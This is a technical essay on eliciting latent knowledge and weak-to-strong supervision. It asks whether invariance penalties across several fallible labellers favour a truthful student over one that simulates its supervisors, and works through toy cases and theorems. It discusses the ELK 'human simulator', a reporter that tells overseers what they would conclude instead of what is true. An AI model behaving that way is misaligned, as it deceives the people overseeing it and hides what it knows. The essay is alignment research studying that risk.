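# Does invariance across supervisors separate truthful predictors from supervisor simulators?

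## Background: truthful students, simulating students and invariance penalties

Machine-learning models often learn from labels that fallible people or programs supply. A model that does well on such labels may have learned to report what is true or to predict what its labellers would say. One proposal for getting a truthful model is to collect labels from several labellers and penalize the model during training whenever its success depends on who supplied the labels.

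Suppose three doctors read chest scans for tumours, and a model learns from their readings. Doctor A tends to mistake old scars for tumours. Doctor B misses very small growths. Doctor C misreads scans from one older make of scanner. All three learned from the same textbook, which describes a rare cancer as a harmless cyst, so they all write "no tumour" on scans of that cancer. After training, the model gets scans that no doctor has read. Does it report whether there is a tumour, or what a doctor would have written?

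A *supervisor* is any source of training labels, such as a person, a weaker model, a rule or a sensor. The *student* is the stronger model that learns from those labels. A *quirk* is an error pattern that only one supervisor has, such as Doctor A's trouble with scars. A *shared error* is a case in which all supervisors give the same wrong label, as happens with the rare cancer.

Training compares the student's answers only with the doctor's labels. A student can score well by working out from the scan whether there is a tumour, since it will then agree with the doctor whenever the doctor is right. It can also score well by predicting from the scan what the doctor will write, which makes it agree with the doctor every time. The two policies give identical answers on every scan the doctor labels correctly, which is most of them.

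In weak-to-strong training, researchers fine-tune a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker supervisor and measure how far the strong model surpasses that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024) used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors, and the larger students usually outperformed them. It had also seemed possible that the students would only imitate their supervisors, because fine-tuning on someone's labels rewards reproducing their errors. But a pretrained model may already represent the task so well that the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

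### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its supervisors cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it with a story about a building called the SmartVault.

The SmartVault protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the building's defences are too complicated for them to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. But a plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same footage as one that swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera, so human ratings can't distinguish them. The predictor still forecasts the footage correctly, and to do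 that for a plan that involves tampering, it has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculation, so the model contains information that the people rating the plans don't have.

Engineers could question the predictor by adding a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They could train it on easy cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's own representation of events into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree in the easy cases, but when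 a plan has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

If the human labels contain a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss (the number that training reduces), which gives it an advantage in training. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, and it is unclear which one training would produce.

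Christiano and colleagues also considered installing more cameras that watch one another. They thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the cameras together. They also disliked the prospect of continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. A camera is a supervisor in the sense above, so adding cameras is a small version of the question about several doctors.

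*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses these two terms to set out the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) broaden the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be a person, and prove that training on feedback alone cannot be guaranteed to avoid it. In the scan example, the direct translator corresponds to a *truthful predictor*, a student that answers with what is true, as far as it can tell. The human simulator corresponds to a student that predicts its supervisor. With one supervisor there is only one thing to predict, but three doctors allow for several kinds of simulator, discussed below.

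### Truth and honesty

The phrase "as far as the student can tell" runs together two properties that are worth separating. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. As implications over statements *S*:

- truthful: states(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*)
- honest: states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*)
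- undeluded: believes(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*)

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone guarantees little, because a student with a mistaken picture of lung disease can sincerely give wrong answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty in language models separately from accuracy, so a model can be inaccurate without counting as dishonest. A student can also be truthful without being honest. If it only repeats the doctors, it is truthful on every scan where they are right.

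Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it names the value to which the model itself assigns the highest probability, given what it observes. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information to infer the right answer is honest exactly when it is truthful.

The distinction matters little for much of the evidence on supervisors, because the experimenter has an answer key and measures truth by scoring the student against it. It matters more in ELK proper, where nobody has the key and the most we can ask of a model is its best guess.

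It also matters for shared errors. A student that answers "no tumour" on the rare cancer may represent the cancer correctly and report the doctors' view anyway. Or it may have absorbed the textbook's mistake and represent the cancer as a cyst, in which case its diagnosis is honest but still wrong. *Truthful AI* gives a similar warning that if training rewards both honesty and false statements, it can unintentionally reward believing the falsehoods. To tell the two students apart, we have to find out what they believe, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

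### Cows, grass and environments

Invariance learning grew out of a different problem, image classifiers that fail in new surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports tests of a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". The paper also describes a classifier trained on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. It misclassified 19% of animal pictures from the locations used in training and 41% from new locations.

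A classifier can learn "grass means cow" because grass predicts cows in its training pictures, and ordinary training uses whatever predicts. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to expose such shortcuts by keeping the sources of data separate. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pasture, and 90% of those in another. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape predicts equally well in both. *Pooled training*, which is ordinary training on all the data together, discards the record of where each picture came from, which is needed to identify grass as a shortcut.

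Each source of data is an *environment*. An *invariance penalty* is a training term that increases the loss when the student's fit to the labels differs between environments. Two versions recur in the literature.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Solving that exactly is hard, because checking each candidate set of features involves a further optimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical substitute called IRMv1:

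$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[\,R^e(\Phi)\;+\;\lambda\,\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\,\right]$$

Here Φ is the student, which turns an input into a score, *e* runs over the training environments, and *R<sup>e</sup>*(Φ) is the student's average loss in environment *e*. The dummy classifier *w* is a single number that multiplies the student's score and stays fixed at 1. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which the loss in environment *e* would change if *w* moved away from 1. The weight λ sets how much this gradient counts, and λ = 0 gives pooled training.

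The gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier shows whether the student is overconfident or underconfident in a given environment. Suppose the two countries also have equally many camels, which stand in deserts at the same rates (80% and 90%). A student that goes by landscape alone is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, so it learns to be 85% confident. That is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second, and with the usual logarithmic loss the gradients are about +0.087 and −0.087. No single rescaling fixes both, so the penalty stays above zero as long as the student relies on landscape. A student that goes by shape, and is right equally often in both countries, can bring both gradients to zero by matching its confidence to its accuracy.

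The *risk variance penalty* (V-REx) is blunter. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines it as:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)\;=\;\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, *m* for the number of environments, *R<sub>e</sub>*(θ) for the student's loss in environment *e*, and Var for the variance of those losses. The weight β balances low loss against equal loss. At β = 0 the formula is pooled training again, and as β grows without limit only equality counts. The landscape student above has losses of about 0.51 and 0.34, with a variance of 0.0075. That looks negligible, but at β = 100 it adds 0.75 to a summed loss of 0.85.

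IRM compares which classifier would be best in each environment, and V-REx compares how large the losses are. A student that answers "fifty-fifty" to every picture is perfectly invariant under both, and only the ordinary loss term penalizes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists this collapse into uninformative features among the known failures of such methods.

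The standard demonstration of invariance penalties, designed to show their benefit, uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour predicts the class very well in the two training environments (80% and 90%), but the relation reverses at test. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports test scores of 17% for pooled training, 67% for IRM and 69% for V-REx, where the best possible score was 75%. It also compares the three methods on four standard benchmarks, including a version of the coloured digits, with settings chosen without using the test data. On each benchmark, the three scores were within a point and a half of one another. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, grants in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. If a penalty fails to remove supervisors' quirks in some experiment, the reasoning behind it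 may still be sound and the optimization poor.

### Three doctors as three environments

In the doctor example, each doctor's labels form one environment. The pictures in the cow example change from country to country while the labels stay correct, but the doctors may label the same scans differently. The hope is that the relation between label and tumour stays the same across doctors, and that everything peculiar to one doctor will show up as variation.

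A student that predicts its supervisors can do so in at least three ways. A *single-supervisor simulator* answers as one particular doctor would, quirks included. A *shared-belief simulator* answers with what all the doctors believe, right or wrong, and drops the individual quirks. A *supervisor-conditional simulator* works out who is labelling and imitates that doctor. Two kinds of scan are enough to tell all of them from a truthful predictor:

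| Student | Old scar (only Doctor A is wrong) | Rare cancer (all three are wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | no tumour | tumour |
| Single-supervisor simulator, copying A | tumour | no tumour |
| Shared-belief simulator | no tumour | no tumour |
| Supervisor-conditional simulator | tumour if A is labelling, otherwise no tumour | no tumour |

The argument about what an invariance penalty does to these students goes as follows.

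1. Quirks differ between supervisors. A student that copies Doctor A's trouble with scars fits A's labels better than B's or C's, so its loss depends on the labeller and the penalty counts against it.
2. The truth does not differ between supervisors. A tumour is a tumour whoever reads the scan, so a truthful predictor should fit all three doctors about equally well, and it passes.
3. Shared beliefs do not differ between supervisors either. A student that answers with whatever all three doctors believe, textbook mistake included, also fits them equally well, and it passes too.

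The claims about quirks and truth explain the method's appeal, and they match how people ordinarily check things. Lopez-Paz imagines a training corpus that endlessly repeats that Berlin is the capital of France. Repetition makes the sentence probable, but a sensible person would look for the same claim on the radio, in encyclopedias and from teachers, and would dismiss it if only one source made it, however large that source was. He considers getting a second clinical opinion a test of this kind of invariance.

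He also concedes the point about shared beliefs in a related case. Asking one language model the same question under many personas can expose answers that depend on the framing, but not errors that run through the model's whole training corpus. For those, he recommends using different models, retrieving outside documents or running experiments on the world. Three doctors who learned from one textbook are in much the same position as three personas of one model. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that invariance methods in general have this problem, because a spurious feature also looks invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors.

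The claim that a truthful predictor passes is safe only for supervisors who are wrong about equally often, because the predictor disagrees with each doctor exactly as often as that doctor is wrong. If A errs on 4% of scans and C on 12%, the truthful predictor's losses are unequal, and V-REx penalises it for the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports this weakness in V-REx, which cannot distinguish a loss that is higher in one environment because the student has learned too little from one that is higher because the labels there are noisier. In the paper's simulations, IRM succeeded on such data where V-REx did poorly. But the labels in those simulations were quantities, and the extra noise left their average unchanged. Doctors give yes-or-no labels. If one doctor reports 96% of real tumours and another 88%, the best confidence to attach to a real tumour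 differs between them, so IRM penalises the truthful predictor too.

The supervisor-conditional simulator slips through by another route. In the ideal case, IRM with the usual classification loss comes down to a condition that Lopez-Paz writes as

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

This condition means that once the features Φ(*X*) that the student extracts from the input *X* are known, the environment *E* that the example came from gives no further information about the label *Y*. Suppose each scan carries a hospital stamp, and each doctor works at a different hospital. If the student's features include the stamp, they already identify the environment, so the condition holds trivially and the student can reproduce every doctor's quirks without penalty. The student can do this only if the input contains a clue to the environment, which it doesn't if all three doctors read the same unmarked scans.

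The shared-belief simulator doesn't need such a clue. Both it and the truthful predictor disagree with each doctor on that doctor's quirks. The truthful predictor also disagrees with all three doctors equally often on the rare cancer, which raises each of its three losses by the same amount and leaves their variance unchanged. So V-REx penalises the two students equally, at any β, and the ordinary loss term favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues made this point about mistakes in one supervisor's labels, and it also holds for three supervisors. To reverse the preference, some of the labels on the rare cancer have to come from outside the doctors' shared beliefs, for instance from biopsies. A small set of labels known to be correct, such as these, is called *trusted labels*.

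## A calculated case with three supervisors and one shared error

The argument about the three doctors can be illustrated with invented numbers. Three supervisors hold fixed opinions on 1,000 yes/no questions. All three are right on 700 of them. Each supervisor also has 60 quirks, which are questions that it alone gets wrong, for a total of 180. On the remaining 120, all three give the same wrong answer. The student knows the right answer to every question and can also predict what each supervisor would say, so its answers depend only on what training rewards.

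To keep the arithmetic simple, let a student's loss on a supervisor be the share of questions on which the two disagree.

| Student | Loss on supervisor 1 | Loss on supervisor 2 | Loss on supervisor 3 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Shared-belief simulator | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 88% |
| Simulator of supervisor 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 82% |

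The truthful predictor is the most accurate student but fits the labels worst, because it disagrees with each supervisor on that supervisor's 60 quirks and on the 120 shared errors. The shared-belief simulator disagrees only on the quirks. The simulator of supervisor 1 never disagrees with supervisor 1, but it disagrees with supervisor 2 on 120 questions, which are supervisor 1's 60 quirks and supervisor 2's 60 quirks. It likewise disagrees with supervisor 3 on 120 questions.

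### One supervisor gives most of the labels

Suppose each question goes to one supervisor at random, with supervisor 1 taking 60% of them and the other two 20% each. Pooled training counts every label equally, so the simulator of supervisor 1 has a pooled loss of

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.048$$

The shared-belief simulator scores 0.06 and the truthful predictor 0.18. Pooled training therefore leads to the simulator of supervisor 1. No other student does better, because the best answer to any kind of question is the one most labels give, and 60% of the labels on supervisor 1's quirks are wrong.

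A penalty of β times the variance of the three losses is now added to each predictor's loss. For the simulator of supervisor 1, the losses 0, 0.12 and 0.12 have an average of 0.08 and a variance of (0.0064 + 0.0016 + 0.0016)/3 = 0.0032. Its total is 0.048 + 0.0032β. The shared-belief simulator's losses have no variance, so its total stays at 0.06. The two totals are equal at β = 3.75, and above that weight the shared-belief simulator wins, as expected from the argument for invariance.

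A student can also copy some of supervisor 1's 60 quirks rather than all or none. If it copies *k* of them, its pooled loss is 0.06 − 0.0002*k* and its variance is 8*k*²/9,000,000. At β = 3.75, a student that copies 30 quirks scores 0.057, which is lower than the score for copying all or none. The best number to copy is 112.5/β, up to the limit of 60, so a stronger penalty gradually reduces the number copied. Copying none scores best only when β exceeds 225.

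As with the rare cancer, the truthful predictor never wins, however large β is. It trails the shared-belief simulator by 0.12, the share of questions on which all three supervisors are wrong. The next section gives the general proof that this kind of error is invisible. Arjovsky and colleagues came close to this point in the dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, that ends their paper. Eric says that if people annotate images almost deterministically, and in the same way in every environment, then predicting the annotations also has an invariant answer. Irma later points out that some labels don't come from looking at the input, such as a tumour biopsy result paired with an X-ray image.

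### Balancing and majority vote

The student learned supervisor 1's quirks because supervisor 1 gave most of the labels. A simpler fix, which needs no penalty, is to weight the three supervisors equally, however many labels each gave. The simulator of supervisor 1 then has an average loss of 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the shared-belief simulator. Copying only a few quirks also raises the average loss, since each copied quirk gains agreement with one supervisor and loses it with two.

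V-REx already includes this fix. The formula in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds up the supervisors' losses regardless of how many labels each gave, so at β = 0 it matches pooled training only if they all gave the same number. With the 60–20–20 split, the sum alone (0.24 against 0.18) is enough to reject the simulator of supervisor 1. An experimenter who compared V-REx with pooled training on such data could easily attribute the sum's effect to the variance penalty.

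Majority voting gives the same student again. Where one supervisor has a quirk, the other two are right, but all three are wrong on the 120 shared errors, so the vote is right on 88% of questions. *DC-W2S* (2026) traces the aggregation of conflicting labels back to the 1970s and notes that recent weak-to-strong research uses plain majority votes. A vote needs several labels for each question. Balancing needs only a record of who gave which label, which an invariance penalty also needs.

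Some evidence on whether to prefer the penalty comes from a related problem, in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a minority group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared balancing with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a method that minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy on the worst group was 73.5% for pooled training, 80.5% for group DRO, and 78.8% for balancing by discarding examples until all groups were the same size, which took about a seventh of group DRO's training time. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, a benchmark on whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, where it scored 78.0% and balancing scored 68.9%. Balancing was slightly ahead on average across the other three. The comparison is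 only suggestive, because group DRO is not an invariance penalty and the groups were kinds of example rather than labellers. In the 1,000-question example, group DRO would also pick the shared-belief simulator, whose worst loss is 0.06.

The variance penalty does do something that balancing doesn't, and a little calculus shows what. Take the average of the *m* supervisors' losses plus β times their variance, and consider how much this total changes when the loss on supervisor *e* changes slightly:

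$$v_e = \frac{1}{m}\left[\,1 + 2\beta\,(R_e - \bar R)\,\right]$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* is the student's loss on supervisor *e*, *R̄* is the average loss over supervisors, and *v<sub>e</sub>* is the pull that supervisor *e*'s labels exert on the student. Because this uses the average loss, a weight of β here corresponds to 3β in V-REx's formula, which uses the sum. At β = 0, each of the three supervisors has a pull of one third. As β grows, the pull increases for supervisors that the student fits badly and decreases for those it fits well, and can eventually push the student away from the latter's labels.

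In effect, the penalty works like a weighted vote among the supervisors on every question, with weights that change during training. The three weights always add up to 1, so when all the supervisors give the same answer, that answer gets the full weight. Changing the weights can make a difference only where the supervisors disagree, so no value of β helps with the 120 shared errors.

### Two supervisors share an error

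The obvious place to look for a benefit is where the majority is wrong. Replace 60 of the 700 easy questions with ones that supervisors 1 and 2 get wrong and supervisor 3 gets right. Perhaps supervisors 1 and 2 had the same teacher. Compare two students that both go along with the 120 errors common to all three supervisors:

| Student | Loss on supervisor 1 | Loss on supervisor 2 | Loss on supervisor 3 | Average | Variance |
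|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority on the 60 new questions | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Answers the 60 new questions correctly | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0008 |

The variances are equal because variance measures how far apart the losses are, regardless of whether the one that differs is higher or lower than the others. The student that copies the majority has the lower average loss, so V-REx favours it at every β and doesn't correct the majority's error.

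Again, there are intermediate students. One that copies the majority on 30 of the 60 questions has a loss of 0.09 on every supervisor. Its variance is therefore zero, and it beats wholesale copying once β exceeds 12.5. But a stronger penalty never reduces the number of copied errors below 30. The student is then right on an arbitrary half of the disputed questions, which is not the intended result. A student that can express uncertainty would get the same effect by answering "fifty-fifty" on all 60. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* works through a similar toy case. When the labels for one type of input vary between environments, both its method and IRM favor a predicted probability of 0.5 on that type.

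IRM reaches that result differently. Suppose some feature, such as an unusual phrase, marks the 60 disputed questions. Where the phrase occurs, supervisors 1 and 2 always give the wrong label and supervisor 3 always gives the right one. Unlike voting, IRM discards the feature even though two of the three supervisors agree, because the feature's relation to the label is unstable across supervisors.

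But the student still has to answer the 60 questions, and its answers depend on what those questions look like without the phrase. If they resemble the easy questions, the student will probably get them right. If they resemble the 120 shared errors, it will probably get them wrong. Neither fallback is strictly invariant. If the 60 questions blend in with all the others outside the shared errors, supervisors 1 and 2 are right on 86% of that combined group and supervisor 3 on 93%, so the best confidence still differs between supervisor 3 and the other two. A fifty-fifty answer does meet the strict condition, provided yes and no are equally common among the 60. So IRM can get the student to stop following the majority, but it can't direct the student to supervisor 3.

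Learning how far to trust each supervisor may work better here. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) train a student on a weighted mixture of several weak models' labels and adjust the weights as the student trains. They use equal weights as one baseline. The student first trains only on the questions on which all the weak models agree, and the weights begin to change afterwards. In the example, it would start with 640 correct answers and the 120 shared errors. If it answered the 60 disputed questions correctly after this phase, it would disagree with supervisor 3 on 6% of questions and with the other two on 12%, so the weight would shift towards supervisor 3. Jeon and colleagues report that the most accurate weak model usually ended up with the most weight.

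Without the starting phase, the student can put too much weight on whichever supervisor it already resembles. In the example, the loss falls to zero if all the weight goes to one supervisor and the student copies that supervisor. But the starting phase also teaches the student the 120 shared errors as firmly as the 640 truths, because items are included based only on whether all three supervisors agree.

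Choosing supervisors without an answer key also has a more general limit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for squared loss and linear students, unlabelled data cannot determine how valuable a given supervisor is to a student, but clean labels can.

### Supervisors of unequal accuracy

This variant uses the original 1,000 questions and the same 120 shared errors, but the supervisors have 20, 60 and 100 quirks instead of 60 each.

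| Student | Loss on supervisor 1 | Loss on supervisor 2 | Loss on supervisor 3 | Average | Variance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00107 | 100% |
| Shared-belief simulator | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00107 | 88% |
| Same, but copies 30 quirks of supervisor 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00027 | 85% |
| Same, but copies 40 quirks of supervisor 3 and 20 of supervisor 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 82% |

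V-REx now penalizes the truthful predictor, as it did with doctors of unequal accuracy. The shared-belief simulator has the same variance, so its advantage remains 0.12 at every β.

The penalty also does some damage that balancing alone would not. Above β = 12.5, the student that copies 30 of supervisor 3's quirks has a lower penalized loss than the plain shared-belief simulator, because β times the 0.0008 it saves in variance exceeds the 0.01 it adds to the average loss. Copying the first such quirk lowers the penalized loss once β exceeds about 6.4. This happens because the penalty changes how much each supervisor's labels count. For the shared-belief simulator at β = 12.5, the pulls are 0 for supervisor 1, one third for supervisor 2 and two thirds for supervisor 3, so the most accurate supervisor's labels no longer count and the least accurate supervisor can outvote the other two. Exact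 equality requires the student to copy 60 quirks, which lowers its accuracy from 88% to 82%.

The truthful predictor also fails IRM's condition, as with the doctors, because its best confidence is 86% for supervisor 1, 82% for supervisor 2 and 78% for supervisor 3. Classifiers normally score on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where those confidences are 1.82, 1.52 and 1.27.

Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, the spread of the label may vary across valid environments, but the average label, given its causes, must stay the same. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the three supervisors' average labels on questions whose true answer is yes are 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56, if each supervisor errs at the same rate on those questions as overall. These averages differ, so by that definition supervisors of unequal accuracy are not valid environments for learning the truth. In *Does Invariant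 Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) make a related observation about the coloured digits, where random flips of a yes/no label do not fit the additive noise that one of IRM's main theorems assumes.

Kamath and colleagues also show that very small differences in error rates can make IRM fail when invariance is strictly enforced. They study a simplified version of the coloured digits with three training environments, where the reliable feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time in each. The usual linear form of IRM, with strict invariance, finds the right predictor. Then they change the three rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the colours, to imitate the random variation of a finite sample. The same method now returns a predictor that always outputs zero. So even if supervisors are equally accurate in the long run,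 their error rates would differ in any real batch of labels, and strict invariance could reject the truthful predictor. The softer version, IRMv1, may still work if λ is not too large for the amount of data.

IRMv1 is also the method that comes closest to selecting the truthful predictor in this example. Suppose each student gives all its answers with one fixed confidence, chosen to fit the three supervisors' labels as a whole. With the usual logarithmic loss, the shared-belief simulator has a penalty of 0.024 and the truthful predictor 0.007. Both misjudge their agreement with supervisors 1 and 3 by four percentage points, but the shared-belief simulator is more confident, and the gradient in IRMv1 grows with confidence. At a λ of about 45 or more, the truthful predictor would beat the shared-belief simulator, but it would still lose to the student that copies 60 quirks and disagrees with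 everyone 8% of the time. That student has no penalty, and its summed loss is 0.84, against 1.41 for the truthful predictor.

One natural repair is to allow for some supervisors being harder to agree with than others. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes comparing environments by *regret*, which is the student's loss minus the lowest loss that any available student could achieve in that environment. In the paper's example, one data source always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 on a coin flip. The student must estimate both averages (0.1 and 0.5) with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared loss. The noisy source has the higher loss with either guess, so minimizing the worst loss means choosing 0.6, which is slightly better for that source and much worse for the other. Minimizing the worst regret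 means choosing 0.3, which has a worst regret of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

With supervisors, this correction helps least when the student is best at predicting their quirks. If the quirks are unpredictable, the lowest achievable losses are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. Subtracting them leaves the truthful predictor with a regret of 0.12 on each supervisor, so no inequality is left to penalize, though the shared-belief simulator still has a lower regret, zero. But the student in this example can copy each supervisor perfectly, so the lowest achievable loss is zero for all three, regret equals loss, and the correction changes nothing.

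*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried a cruder correction in its simulations with unequal noise, subtracting the variance of the labels in each environment from the loss. This did not solve the problem, and it made results worse in settings where V-REx had worked. The variance of the labels includes the part that a good student can predict, so it is a poor estimate of the noise.

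### The student can tell who is labelling

Everything so far assumes that the student gives a question the same answer whoever labels it. If the input instead reveals the labeller, as the hospital stamp did on the scans, the supervisor-conditional simulator agrees with every label. Its three losses and their variance are then all zero, and it meets IRM's condition trivially, as before. No student can do better under pooled training, balancing, V-REx or IRM at any penalty weight. In the original example its true accuracy is 82%, because it reproduces the quirks of whichever supervisor is labelling and all the shared errors. It is also unclear what it would do after training, when nobody is labelling and the clue is missing or misleading.

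A question's subject can also reveal the supervisor, less blatantly than a stamp, if supervisor 1 labels mostly legal questions and supervisor 2 mostly medical ones. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that a flexible enough model can be almost optimal under the IRM penalty, and almost identical to the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments, while relying on the shortcut elsewhere. In environments that differ enough from those in training, it gives the same answers as a model trained on the pooled data for nearly every input. By analogy, a student could pass the test on its three supervisors without having learned anything that would hold for a fourth.

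Even if no single question identifies the labeller, a batch of questions might. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context is Environment* that models should use the unlabelled examples they have just seen to infer their environment and adapt to it, and they report significantly better performance in new environments. This is sensible when the environments are, say, different cameras and the labels are correct in all of them, but when the environments are fallible supervisors, adapting means imitating whoever is labelling.

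A large enough student can also make the penalties vanish by memorization. If each question has only one label, the student can learn every label, including the supervisors' quirks, so that its losses and the penalties all approach zero. This happened in the coloured-digit experiments of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, where training on the pooled data for long enough reduced both the IRMv1 penalty and the variance penalty, even though neither was part of the objective. The paper recommends raising the penalty weight after the model has learned useful features but before it starts to memorize.

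The loophole closes if every supervisor labels the same questions and nothing in the input, including the order and grouping of the questions, shows whose label the student has to predict. (Studies of real annotators, covered in a later section, suggest that hiding identity takes some care.) The student then has to give the same answer whichever supervisor's label it is predicting, so it can't match all the labels when supervisors disagree. In the original example, one supervisor disagrees with the other two on each of the 180 quirks, so any student must disagree with at least one label on each. Even a student that memorizes the labels therefore has at least 180 disagreements in 3,000 labels, an average loss of at least 0.06.

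The shared-belief simulator achieves exactly that minimum. Meeting the condition also requires three labels per question, and a majority vote over those labels produces the same student in the original example, with no penalty to tune.

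## What theorems say about recovering truth from several supervisors

No penalty weight removed the 120 shared errors in the 1,000-question example, and this doesn't depend on the invented numbers or on the kind of penalty. Write *f*(*x*) for the correct answer to question *x*, and write supervisor *j*'s label as the correct answer plus an error:

$$g_j(x)=f(x)+e_j(x)$$

Now pick any function *h*, add it to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

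$$g_j(x)=\big[f(x)+h(x)\big]+\big[e_j(x)-h(x)\big]$$

All the labels fit a world in which the truth is *f* and one in which it is *f* + *h* equally well. A training method that uses only the questions and labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same student.

In the example, *h* can be the difference between the shared belief and the truth. Each supervisor makes 180 errors in the first world. In the second world the shared belief is the truth, so each supervisor makes only the 60 errors from its own quirks. On each of the 120 questions where the worlds differ, a yes/no answer is right in exactly one of them. The student therefore gets at least 60 of these questions wrong in at least one world, whatever the method. Adding supervisors who hold the same belief doesn't lower that minimum.

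The student may know which world it is in, because its pretraining could have taught it things that the supervisors don't know. But nothing in the labels rewards it for answering accordingly. To break the tie, a method needs information from elsewhere or an assumption about the truth or the errors. (The hope that training happens to favour truthful students is one such assumption.)

### Choosing between supervisors

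Li and Cai call the shift elementary and ask which practical decisions it affects. In their setting, a student learns from a mixture of the supervisors' labels, and someone has to choose each supervisor's weight.

We can use disagreements between supervisors to work out how far each supervisor is from the average supervisor, but not how far the average is from the truth. When we subtract one supervisor's label from another's, the truth cancels and only the difference between their errors remains. If three thermometers read 19, 20 and 21 degrees, they differ from their average by −1, 0 and +1, whether the room is at 20 degrees or at 25.

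It would be convenient if this missing information made no difference to the choice of weights. Li and Cai give a small example in which it does. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. Two supervisors give the labels

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

and the truth is either ½*u* + *v* (world A) or −½*u* − *v* (world B). The student can use *u* and *z* but has no way to represent *v*. From supervisor 1 it learns 2*u* + *z*, and from supervisor 2 it learns −2*u* + *z*. The inputs, the labels and the trained students are identical in the two worlds, yet the average squared errors are very different:

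| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

A student trained on supervisor 1 does worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B. The best mixture for each world gives the student a loss of 2 in that world and 3 in the other. Equal weights give 2.25 in both, which is 0.25 more than the best mixture. Li and Cai prove that without trusted labels, no rule for choosing weights can guarantee a smaller excess, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

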